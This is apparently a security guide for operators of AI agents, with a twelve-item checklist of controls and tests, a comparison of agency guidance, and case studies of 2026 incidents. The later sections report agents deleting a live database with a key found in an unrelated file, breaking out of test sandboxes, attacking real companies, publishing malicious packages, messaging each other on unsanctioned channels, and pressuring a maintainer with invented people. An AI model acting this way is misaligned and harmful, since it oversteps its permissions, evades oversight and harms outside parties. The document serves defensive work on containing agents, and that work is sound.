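NVIDIA's red team calls sandboxing "the only reliable boundary" for generated code, and the PandasAI case supports this. A filter has to recognise harmful code, whereas a sandbox without network access blocks every connection, whatever the code. In the invented example, the detector missed five harmful scripts, and only the sandbox would limit what they did. NVIDIA still recommends filtering as an extra layer, but warns that relying on it alone gives a false sense of security.

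Isolation does little to prevent an agent from doing harm with systems it is allowed to use. Anthropic keeps a log of such cases from its own staff's use of agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

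Narrower permissions would prevent some of this and should come first. But some tasks involve deleting branches, and no fixed permission can determine whether the user meant to delete these particular ones. The thesis describes the same gap in its table of permitted actions, where a permitted action with a harmful purpose passes every test. To catch such an action, a model or a person has to compare it with the user's request.

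An operator can therefore use fixed limits for actions that are never acceptable during a task, and model reviewers for actions that may or may not be acceptable depending on what the user wanted. The reviewers will miss some unacceptable actions, so important data also needs backups.

The requirements below treat checks as an added layer. The last requirement guards against a false sense of security, because it is not met if the sandbox depends on a filter.

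| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| A script runs only after passing every required check, and the harness runs the exact version that passed | Switch off one check and submit a script. Then restore the check and alter a script after it has passed. The harness refuses both |
| The installer accepts only approved packages, at the pinned version and with the recorded hash | Request a harmless package that isn't on the list, then change one byte of an approved package. Both installations fail |
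| The operator knows how often each detector misses harmful scripts and flags harmless ones | Add safe imitations of harmful scripts to a sample of real ones and count both kinds of error. They are close to the rates on record |
| The harness passes on a result only if it matches what the user asked for | Have a script leave out a tenth of the rows. The harness rejects the chart |
| The sandbox's limits hold without any of these checks | Switch off all the checks and repeat the tests for isolation, network access and credentials. Every test still passes |

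## How is the checklist applied to agent deployments?

The requirements for permissions, isolation, networks, credentials, run limits and checks come to more than thirty. Few teams will test that many before every release, but most of them fit under twelve items:

| Item | Requirement | Harmless test | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Software outside the model refuses any action that no current rule allows. No approval lets the agent change files that trusted programs run or follow automatically | Try to read a decoy file outside the task's folders through every tool, then try to add a comment to a settings file. Every attempt fails | The rules in force, and the refusals |
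| Isolation | Where outsiders can influence the code, one flaw in the kernel or runtime that runs it doesn't expose other customers' data or important credentials | Start sandboxes for two test customers and list everything that depends on each one's kernel or runtime. Neither list includes the other's data or an important credential | Both lists, with software versions |
| Disposal | Every session starts from a clean copy. When it ends, the system deletes everything except the outputs the user asked for | Leave a marker file and a running program, end the session, and look for both in a new one. Neither appears | The search results and the deletion record |
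| Egress | Code can reach only the destinations, operations and accounts that the current stage needs | Try to reach test servers on the internet and the internal network, then send an allowed service a request from a second test account. Every attempt fails | Results from inside the sandbox, and the servers' own logs |
| Credentials | Code can read no credential that the operator hasn't approved for the task, and the operator can revoke one session's access alone | Plant decoy keys on the host and search a new sandbox for them. Then revoke one of two sessions. No decoy appears, and only the revoked session loses access | The search results, and how long the revocation took |
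| Resource limits | Every run has limits, every task has one budget, and reaching either ends the work | Run a harmless script that exceeds each limit, then a task that always fails. The harness stops them all | Which limit stopped each run, and when |
| Inputs | The harness rejects files of the wrong type or size, and nothing the model reads can widen the agent's permissions | Submit an oversized file, then a document that asks for a marker file outside the task's folders. The harness rejects the first, and the marker never appears | The rejection, and a list of the files that changed |
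| Code and dependencies | Only the exact code that passed the checks runs, and the installer accepts only approved packages | Alter a script after it has passed, then request a harmless unapproved package. The system refuses both | Hashes of both versions of the script, and the installer's refusal |
| Outputs | No program outside the sandbox opens or runs a file from it until the harness has confirmed that the file is an expected output | Leave an extra, harmless file beside the real output. Nothing on the host opens it | The host's file access log |
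| Human approval | A person who can see the effect approves each high-impact action beforehand, and the approval covers only that action | Approve a harmless test action, then request it again. The system asks again | What the prompt showed, who answered, and when |
| Logs | Someone who has only the records can reconstruct a run, and the code can't change them | Try to reach the log store from the sandbox, then ask an uninvolved colleague to describe a test run. The attempt fails and the description is right | The refusal and the colleague's account |
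| Stopping | One command ends all the agent's work, cuts off its access and keeps the evidence | Stop a run that has started a second process, opened a connection and queued a job elsewhere. All three end | When each one ended, and the saved disk |

Most items combine two results. This keeps the list short but can hide a failure, so the record should show which result failed. An operator can also restore the fuller requirements for the items that matter most.

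The input test depends on how the model behaves. If the model ignores the planted instruction, the test doesn't check the permissions, so a fixed script should attempt the same write.

### A coding agent on a developer's computer

The shop's developer runs a coding agent on a laptop that also holds personal files, other projects and keys to the company's servers. Permissions, credentials and outputs need the strictest rules here because the agent starts with access to nearly everything the developer can reach.

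Many coding agents put only their shell commands in a sandbox. The file editor, the search tool and any add-ons may run outside it, restricted only by the application itself. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole code editor and everything it starts, and running it all under a separate user account where possible. The decoy test on this laptop therefore has to go through the editor and the add-ons as well as the shell.

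Long tasks are another reason to put permissions in software. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness may compress the conversation partway through a task and lose an earlier instruction, such as one to leave the checkout page alone. A software rule that blocks changes to that page stays in force for the whole task. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about losing instructions this way in its interim advice of August 2026, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The agency suggests repeating critical instructions but advises against relying on prompts alone.

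Credentials can leave the laptop without any script sending them. According to OWASP, coding assistants send open files, the project's structure and terminal output to the company that runs the model. A network rule for scripts doesn't cover this traffic, and blocking it would stop the agent from working. AI tools read straight from the disk, so telling version control software to ignore a file doesn't hide it from them. OWASP advises keeping secrets out of the project folder, using the tool's own exclusion list, and inspecting what the tool sends. For the stricter test, the developer can put a decoy key in an excluded file and search the outgoing requests for it.

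The outputs need attention because agents routinely change more than the user asked for, including package lists, build settings and unrelated tests. Reviewers focused on the discount bug tend to miss these edits, which OWASP calls the most common review failure in agentic coding. The harness can help by flagging any file in its list of changes that is outside the pricing module.

Agent deployments can discard sandboxes less often than shared services can. NVIDIA accepts rebuilding a virtual machine on a schedule, such as weekly, when creating a fresh one for each task would be too slow. With a weekly rebuild, leftover data from one developer's tasks accumulates for up to a week, which is tolerable if the sandbox never held an important key.

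### A hosted service for many customers

A weekly rebuild would be a serious fault in the hosted chart tool, because one customer's spreadsheet could still be there when the next customer used the tool. This deployment needs stricter isolation, disposal, resource limits and logging.

Turner describes an NCSC scale for isolation that runs from an agent sharing a machine with other workloads, with nothing between them, to an agent on dedicated hardware. Few chart tools could afford a physical machine for each customer, but a virtual machine for each is probably enough. The agency also advises operators to separate the agent, its supporting systems and the model where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. For the chart tool, this means keeping the log store and the model's weights off the host that runs the scripts, in case a script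 escapes its sandbox.

Resource limits are mostly a convenience on a laptop, where a runaway script disrupts one person's work. In a hosted service, it can stop everyone's charts, and an attacker can open an account to cause this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn of "sponge attacks", which deliberately use up computing power, memory or calls to other services. The stricter checklist item sets limits for each customer as well as each run. To test it, an assessor can have one test customer use its full allowance and check that another still gets a chart on time.

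The logs become sensitive because they describe many customers' work. A customer who asks for their own records shouldn't receive anyone else's. An assessor can check this with two test accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

Human approval adds little in this deployment because a sales manager can't judge twenty lines of Python, and a script with no network access or credentials has no high-impact action to approve. The operator can mark the item as not applicable and give the reason. If the tool later gets a button that emails the chart to clients, that reason no longer holds.

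### An agent in a build pipeline

A build pipeline is a series of automatic steps that test, package and sometimes publish software whenever somebody proposes a change. Suppose the shop accepts proposals from outside contributors, and an agent in its pipeline reads each one, fixes failing tests and can change the repository.

Running an agent in a pipeline is the most dangerous of the three deployments. A stranger can start the agent by submitting text, nobody is watching when it runs, and the pipeline may hold credentials for the whole organisation. The agent's changes then run on other people's machines. OWASP calls this the confused deputy problem at scale. The checklist therefore has stricter requirements for credentials, inputs, code and dependencies, human approval, and stopping the agent.

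The best defence is probably to divide the work. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separate roles for agents, such as one that reads and another that acts. In the shop's pipeline, one job could read the stranger's proposal and write a repair, with no credentials and no access to the repository. A second job, running ordinary software without a model, would check the repair and save it as a separate branch, using a credential that allows nothing else. A planted instruction could still produce a bad repair, but the job that read it would have no credentials to steal and nothing to publish.

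OWASP also advises filtering each proposal's title, description, comments and code before the agent reads them, which is worth doing as an extra layer of defense.

The pipeline should also check who is making a request. In one of the joint guidance's scenarios, an agent has broad permission to install updates on a company's devices. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. The stricter input test is to send a harmless request from an account that isn't authorized to make it and confirm that the pipeline refuses.

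Some files in a repository run automatically when anyone builds, installs or tests the software. OWASP calls for explicit approval of any generated change to these files. Pipelines also use ready-made steps from other projects, and OWASP advises pinning each one to an exact version that its owner can't later replace.

Tests need similar protection. OWASP recommends automatic warnings when a proposal removes tests or reduces the number of checks in them. A maintainer (a person in charge of the repository) can then decide whether the change is justified.

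A maintainer should also approve each change before it is merged into the main version of the code. OWASP goes further and calls for approval before a pipeline agent pushes any change or touches sensitive resources. If the agent's credential can only create separate branches, the operator could reasonably approve those pushes in advance so that the maintainer can focus on the merge.

An agent in a pipeline is harder to stop because a finished job may have started others. The operator needs to be able to cancel those jobs and restore the repository to its last good version. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running autonomous experiments during office hours first, which suits pipelines well. The operator could let the agent work at night once the stop command has worked in a few drills.

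### Who is responsible for each item

Every agent needs a named owner. ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly*, advice from a professional body for accountants, makes one person responsible for an agent's performance, access, safeguards, actions and outcomes. People then know whom to contact, but one person can't configure the kernel, review packages and respond to alarms at night. The owner can be accountable for the whole deployment while a team runs each control and keeps its test results.

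The assignments might look like this, with an asterisk on each item that is stricter than the basic checklist:

| Item | Developer's computer | Hosted service | Build pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Security team* | Product team | Maintainers |
| Isolation | IT team | Platform team* | Build team |
| Disposal | Developer | Platform team* | Build team |
| Egress | Security team | Platform team | Build team |
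| Credentials | Security team* | Platform team | Security team* |
| Resource limits | Developer | Platform team* | Build team |
| Inputs | Developer | Product team | Maintainers* |
| Code and dependencies | Engineering lead | Product team | Maintainers* |
| Outputs | Developer* | Product team | Maintainers |
| Human approval | Developer | Product team | Maintainers* |
| Logs | Security team | Security team* | Security team |
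| Stopping | Developer and security team | Engineer on call | Engineer on call* |

In a small company, one person may do the work of several of these teams. The developer still shouldn't be the only one who can loosen the laptop's permissions, because those rules have to hold when the developer is in a hurry.

OWASP holds whoever accepts generated code responsible for it, and rejects "the AI wrote it" as an excuse. That principle works for the pricing module, which somebody reads and keeps, but nobody accepts or even sees the chart script, so the service's operator has to be responsible for it.

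Blaming the reviewer also has limits. Anthropic's testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through, and telling them they were accountable might not have helped much. If a maintainer approves a harmful change after reading eighty others that day, the person who decided to send them that many should share the responsibility.

### Recording an exception

Sooner or later, something urgent won't fit the rules. Suppose the shop's payment provider releases a new package and will soon stop supporting the old one, but the package review takes two weeks. If there's no official way to make an exception, someone will probably turn off the check and forget to turn it back on.

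An exception record for the pipeline could contain:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Item | Code and dependencies |
| What it allows | One exact version of one package, in the pipeline only |
| Reason | The old package stops working before the review ends |
| Risk | Harmful code in the package could run during a build |
| Temporary safeguard | The build runs with no credentials and no network access after installation |
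| Owner | The head of payments, who accepts the risk and has to end the exception |
| Approver | The security lead |
| Expiry | 17:00 on 11 December, two weeks after approval |
| What happens then | The installer refuses the package again |

The owner and the approver of an exception should be different people, since the owner usually wants the exception. The expiry date should be in the rule the installer enforces as well as in the record, so that access ends even if everyone forgets. An assessor can test this by creating a five-minute exception for a harmless package and trying to install the package after the exception expires.

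The Australian Signals Directorate applies the same idea to agents that pass permissions to each other. It wants every grant to have an expiry timer and a recorded chain showing where it came from. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own permissions, so they shouldn't be able to create or extend an exception either.

Renewing an exception should require a new decision and a new reason. After two or three renewals, the exception has become normal practice, and the operator should either change the requirement openly or fix the system.

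Someone should also read all the open exceptions together, because two that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. For example, one might let a stage read customer records while another lets the same stage contact an outside service. If that stage also reads text from strangers, it has everything needed for the data theft that Willison describes.

Some items, such as a way to stop the agent and records it can't edit, shouldn't have exceptions. If either is missing, the operator may not find out that another exception has gone wrong.

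### How four published guides compare

The twelve items draw on several sources. Four documents are especially relevant to how the items differ from existing guidance.

NVIDIA's red team has the shortest list. Its three mandatory controls block connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the workspace, and writes to configuration files anywhere. It recommends six more:

- blocking reads outside the workspace
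- putting the whole code editor in the sandbox
- giving the sandbox its own kernel
- asking for approval every time an action would break the rules
- supplying only the secrets a task needs
- clearing out or rebuilding the sandbox

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* lists things to do and avoid in 14 sections, and is most detailed on packages, tests and build files. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026, covers all kinds of agents, from design to daily operation.

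The NCSC helped write that guidance and published its own interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC said formal guidance would eventually replace the advice. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* still called it interim in mid-November, and press coverage up to late November mentions no replacement. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* shows that the new advice the NCSC published on 24 November covers a different problem, defending a network against attackers who use agents.

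The main differences are below. The last column follows Turner's account.

| | NVIDIA | OWASP | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NCSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Users of coding agents | Teams that write software with AI tools | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Organisations that give agents significant autonomy |
| Network | Mandatory limits on where code can connect | Block outgoing access that the task doesn't need | Human approval for outgoing traffic where mistakes are costly | Deny by default where possible |
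| Isolation | A separate kernel, as a recommendation | A container, restricted shell, virtual machine or temporary workspace | Separate domains for high-risk agents | Several layers, up to dedicated hardware |
| Human approval | For each exception, every time, but never for protected files | Before anyone merges generated code | Before any high-impact action | Depends on the consequences |
| Logs | Not covered | Pipeline agents' actions, and who approved each change | All of an agent's operations, in logs it can't write to | Transcripts and sandbox logs, unchangeable where possible |
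| Stopping | Not covered | Not covered | Interruption during a task, and a way back to a known good version | An immediate halt that can also cut network and model connections |

All four documents recommend a sandbox, narrow permissions and credentials limited to the task. They also recommend restricting network access, some more strongly than others. An operator who has taken none of these measures can start with them without worrying about which document to follow.

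The sources disagree most about which tasks organisations should give agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A strict reading would rule out the pipeline agent, and possibly the chart tool if the sales figures are confidential. NVIDIA and OWASP assume that developers already use agents on valuable code. The NCSC's August advice starts from how much autonomy a task needs and how much risk the organisation accepts, and it covers agents with access to live systems.

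The NCSC also signed the stricter document, so it presumably thinks organisations should start with low-risk tasks and means the August advice for those that have gone further. That order is sensible, and the shop could follow it by spending a few months with an agent that only comments on proposals before letting one change the repository.

Guidance also conflicts on whether agents can approve each other's work. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. OWASP says a favourable AI review does not replace a human one. OWASP's rule is safer for code that will be merged into the repository, because AI reviewers built on similar models can miss the same flaws. Agent approval seems fine for labelling a proposal or rerunning a test, where a mistake is easy to undo.

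NVIDIA's list leaves out logs, resource limits and a procedure for stopping a run. These gaps make sense for a list about developers working at the keyboard. A stop procedure is less pressing there because the developer can close the program, though even a developer's laptop needs some records. A company that copied the list for its pipeline would have none of these three controls.

OWASP's list of acceptable sandboxes is too broad, because either a restricted shell or a virtual machine satisfies it, even though a virtual machine isolates code much more strongly. The checklist's isolation item is stricter where outsiders can influence the code, which is consistent with NVIDIA's preference for a separate kernel.

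Only the NCSC gives network access a numbered scale. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, sets out the four levels:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach an approved list of destinations.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. It can reach nothing outside, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

The laptop agent that downloads packages is at level 2. The chart tool is at level 3 if its harness calls an outside model, even though its scripts have no network connection. Operators should therefore record the network access of the code and of the harness separately. Data can still leave at level 3, as the uploads through Anthropic's own service showed in the Cowork case.

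The NCSC also asks operators to make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders to identify, which the twelve items don't cover. For instance, operators can use internet addresses that anyone can trace to the company. If the shop's agent floods a stranger's server with requests, the server's owner knows whom to call. Operators whose agents contact other people's systems should add this measure to the egress item.

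### When to test again

A passing result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends evaluating agents under changes in their models, tools and access, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC wants organisations to reassess regularly how much autonomy their agents have. Repeating all twelve tests after every small change would be excessive, so the operator can start with the items that each change is most likely to affect:

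| Change | Test first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Isolation, egress, code and dependencies, human approval | It may find weaknesses that the old one missed, and detectors may make different mistakes on its code |
| New tool | Permissions, credentials, logs, stopping | It may run outside the sandbox or start work somewhere else |
| New permission | Permissions, human approval, credentials | It may make a harmless action dangerous in combination with another |
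| New data source | Inputs, egress, logs | It may bring in strangers' instructions or more private data |

New models deserve the most attention because their abilities can increase suddenly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and an NCSC official warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a sandbox will contain a new model because it contained an earlier one.

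The checklist's fixed scripts make the same attempts whatever the model, so they can confirm that a new release hasn't changed the configuration, but they can't show what a more capable model might do. To learn that, the operator also needs specialists, or the model itself, to look for weaknesses in an isolated copy of the system that holds nothing real. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regular tests of whether agents can get around monitors, filters and human approval. It also cautions that a model may behave differently during evaluation, so a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence than a connection that the sandbox refused.

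Models and tools can change without the operator's involvement. A hosted model can change while keeping the same name, so it is better to request an exact version where the provider offers one. OWASP warns of tools whose behaviour changes after someone has approved them, and advises comparing each tool's current description with a saved copy. A tool whose description has changed should be treated as a new tool.

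A data source is easy to overlook because connecting one may take only a click. If the sales manager links the chart tool to a shared inbox, anyone who knows the address can send text to the model. The harness should treat that connection as a request to change the rules and block it until the input and egress tests pass.

If a test fails after a change, the operator can usually keep the old version running while someone fixes the problem. This is no longer possible once the provider retires the old model, so the operator should begin testing its replacement well before the retirement date.

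## Do these controls work in practice?

A passed test shows that a control meets its requirement, but not that the requirement prevents harm. Four incidents in 2026 give some evidence about whether such requirements prevent harm. In each one, agents damaged real systems or tried to, and the organisations involved published detailed accounts.

Three of the four incidents happened while organisations were testing how well models can hack. The testers had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full abilities. The fourth, the deletion of a database at a small company called PocketOS, happened during ordinary use.

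The four cases can show how controls fail, but not how often, because they aren't a representative sample. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. And nobody publishes a report when a sandbox successfully blocks a connection.

### PocketOS: a key that could do anything

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in the test environment when it ran into a login problem. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It used a key it found in an unrelated file to delete the live database in nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

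The main missing control was a limit on the key. Crane had created it to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. He says Railway's keys couldn't be limited. Railway's account of the incident, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower keys existed but the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, trying the key on a test volume would have shown what it could do.

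Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. The agent also broke written rules against destructive actions. Crane quotes its "confession", which lists those rules. This is good evidence that written rules alone don't prevent destructive actions, though a model's later explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it acted.

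Backups limited the harm. Crane at first thought the newest usable backup was three months old, and he spent the Saturday rebuilding customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, which keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, later recovered all the data. Crane apparently didn't know about those copies when he wrote his account. By 1 May, Railway (2026) had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

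None of the twelve checklist items requires backups or a delay before permanent deletion, so the list needs another: "Someone can restore any important data that an agent's credentials can delete." To test it, an assessor can use the agent's credential to delete a test database and have a colleague restore it. The backups must be stored where the agent's credential can't reach them.

### Anthropic: an open connection nobody had checked

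In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic's partner Irregular provided the test environments, which should have had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left a connection open.

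The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they mostly took the real systems they found for part of the exercise. The results were:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its live data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. It was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it.
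- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

There was no network control in place for the models to defeat. The checklist's egress test would have found the open connection in seconds. Anthropic agrees that it would have helped to check every internet path beforehand and to monitor the runs as they happened. The company kept transcripts and found all three incidents by the day after it started looking, but the earliest of those transcripts had been available since April.

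Few controls limited the harm. The public package registry's security systems removed the malicious package, but the two victims Anthropic had contacted hadn't noticed anything. The research model stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it had reached a real system. Anthropic hopes this means newer models behave better, but cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

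Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of all the runs had an open connection. If only a few dozen did, the rate among them would be far higher.

### AISI: internet access on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

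The agents ran in virtual machines, and AISI found that none tried to escape or to attack AISI's own systems. The missing control was a limit on what the agents could do with their network connection. AISI already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The nine runs may therefore reflect that agent's influence more than how often Mythos 5 would do this alone.

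In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to put pressure on its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no harm from any of the 19 actions, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on someone's vigilance.

Human approval worked here, although Anthropic's testers had let most planted commands through. It probably mattered that the maintainer was judging an odd proposal from a stranger, while the testers were reviewing the latest of many routine requests from their own assistant.

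A sandbox also helped a member of the public who suspected the agent's code. They opened it in an isolated environment built for examining such code, which held nothing worth stealing. In Anthropic's case, one of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package was a security company's scanner, which installs packages to look for malware. Unlike the sandbox, the scanner had credentials within reach. The package sent them out, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company.

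AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The stop procedure worked well, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions while a test runs.

It says open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, but that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. An exception record with an expiry date would have forced somebody to reconsider.

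### OpenAI and Hugging Face: controls that agents overcame

OpenAI's agents got past the controls on their sandboxes. The sandboxes had no direct internet access and received software packages through an internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated this arrangement. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its data-processing workers, and took credentials and some private data.

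Unknown flaws are the hardest failure to prevent, but OpenAI's technical report also describes several ordinary ones.

The sandboxes all had access to the same package service, and many runs shared one credential for it. With that credential, agents that should have been working alone could leave each other messages, and in May they did so without exploiting any flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what followed for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of that investigation, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, that used the unsanctioned channel from 7 to 13 July.

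Old material also survived between runs. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used it to regain administrator access. This is the disposal problem in a shared service instead of a sandbox. An assessor who looked for leftover files only in new sandboxes would have missed the key.

On the same day, agents broke out of a container through a kernel flaw that was already public. The twelve items include recording software versions but not installing updates. An operator should add a deadline for installing security fixes, with a shorter one for anything that untrusted code can reach.

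The slowest part was the response. OpenAI's own dates show how many chances it had:

- Late May: an internal team sees an agent using the message channel, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run needn't stop.
- 5 July: after an outage, responders find that agents have taken over the package service. They take it offline and rebuild it.
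- 7 July: the evaluations resume. Agents are back on the internet the next day.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken in.
- 19 July: another alert starts the investigation that leads OpenAI to its own agents a day later.
- 29 July: OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the models involved, six days after teams had reported them all shut down.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In June, detection worked because responders connected the alert to the right evaluation, but no rule required them to stop the evaluation. The checklist's stopping test shows only that the command works, so a drill should also test whether the person on call will use it. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish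 within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Hugging Face did more than OpenAI to limit the harm. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face's automated monitoring detected the intrusion, and staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Using a log of more than 17,000 events, it reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days.

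Hugging Face tried to analyse the log with commercial language models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. Operators who plan to investigate incidents with a model should first test the model on an old attack log.

Hugging Face ran code from a dataset that a stranger had uploaded, on a machine where that code could reach credentials for the rest of the company. Security checklists for untrusted code are meant to prevent this mistake.

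### Agents with and without safeguards

Incidents can't show what would have happened with a different control. To find out, OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. It ran the model in the bare research setup, and again with the harness and standing instructions that customers get. In preliminary experiments, the rate was more than 100 times lower with the customer setup.

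This is a large effect, and the best argument in the four cases for giving the model clear instructions about its limits. But the harness and the instructions changed together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. OpenAI also doesn't report how many tasks the agents still solved, which matters because an agent that gave up immediately would get a perfect score on this test.

A hundredfold reduction may also be too small. OpenAI doesn't publish the starting rate, but if it was 50%, the safeguards would cut it to 0.5%, or six agents in 1,200. In July, one agent's discovery was enough because that agent could share it with the others.

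OpenAI similarly says that its current monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Its monitors weren't running on these evaluations. But the company improved its monitoring for exactly this kind of behaviour during the investigation, and a detector usually does well on a case its designers have just studied. And the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach but didn't prevent it.

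Another of OpenAI's findings is easier to act on. No model had ever solved 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message channel. Such tasks made up 22% of the evaluation (198 of 898), and some may be impossible. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join these discussions, but this isn't a controlled comparison, since hard tasks take longer anyway. AISI saw something similar in some of its runs, where a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents in other runs misbehaved with correct instructions.

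Both cases support giving the agent a fixed budget for each task and an easy way to give up. If the online shop's failing test can't pass without a change to the checkout page, "I couldn't fix this within my permissions" should count as a good answer.

An operator choosing controls also needs to know how much they reduce the work that gets finished. Santos-Grueiro's experiments with PORTICO are more useful for this than OpenAI's comparison because they measured completed tasks as well as violations. A company could run a similar comparison on 50 past bugs from its own repository, under two sets of permissions, before imposing the stricter set on everyone.

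### Surveys of incidents and controls

A widely repeated figure is that 65% of enterprises have had an incident with an AI agent. It comes from a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey, commissioned by the security company Token Security and published on 21 April. According to The Paypers, 418 IT and security professionals answered online in January. Token Security describes the figure as the share of organisations with at least one security incident in the past year involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow".

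That wording is so broad that an ordinary script that emails the wrong customer might count as an autonomous workflow. The figure also doesn't separate harm caused by an agent from harm caused by a person using one. People who have had trouble with agent security may also be more likely to answer a survey about it.

In the survey, 65% of respondents had an incident, and 61% of that group reported exposed data, or about 40% of all respondents (0.65 × 0.61).

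Five days earlier, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) had published another survey, commissioned by Zenity, in which 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The margin of error for a survey of 418 people is only about five percentage points, so most of the 18-point gap probably comes from who answered and what the surveys asked. Both sponsors sell protection for agents. Together, the surveys support the claim that incidents are common, but neither gives a rate reliable enough for an operator's risk calculation.

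Questions about the controls are more useful. In the Zenity survey, 53% said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions. In the Token Security survey, 82% had agents in their systems that they hadn't known about. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% couldn't clearly separate agents' activity from people's. Such a company would fail the logging item and have trouble counting its own incidents, which is another reason to distrust the 65% figure.

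All of these are people's impressions of their employers' systems. Prasakis's smaller survey of coding-agent users also relied on self-reports. Records of use, such as Anthropic's count of coding-agent sessions that start with permission checks bypassed, are better evidence. But that count doesn't show whether those sessions ran inside a separate sandbox, where bypassing the checks might be reasonable.

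### Would certification help?

AISI ends its post by urging organisations to require Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed certificate for basic security measures, throughout their supply chains. The certificate isn't specific to AI, and the post gives no figures for how well the scheme works.

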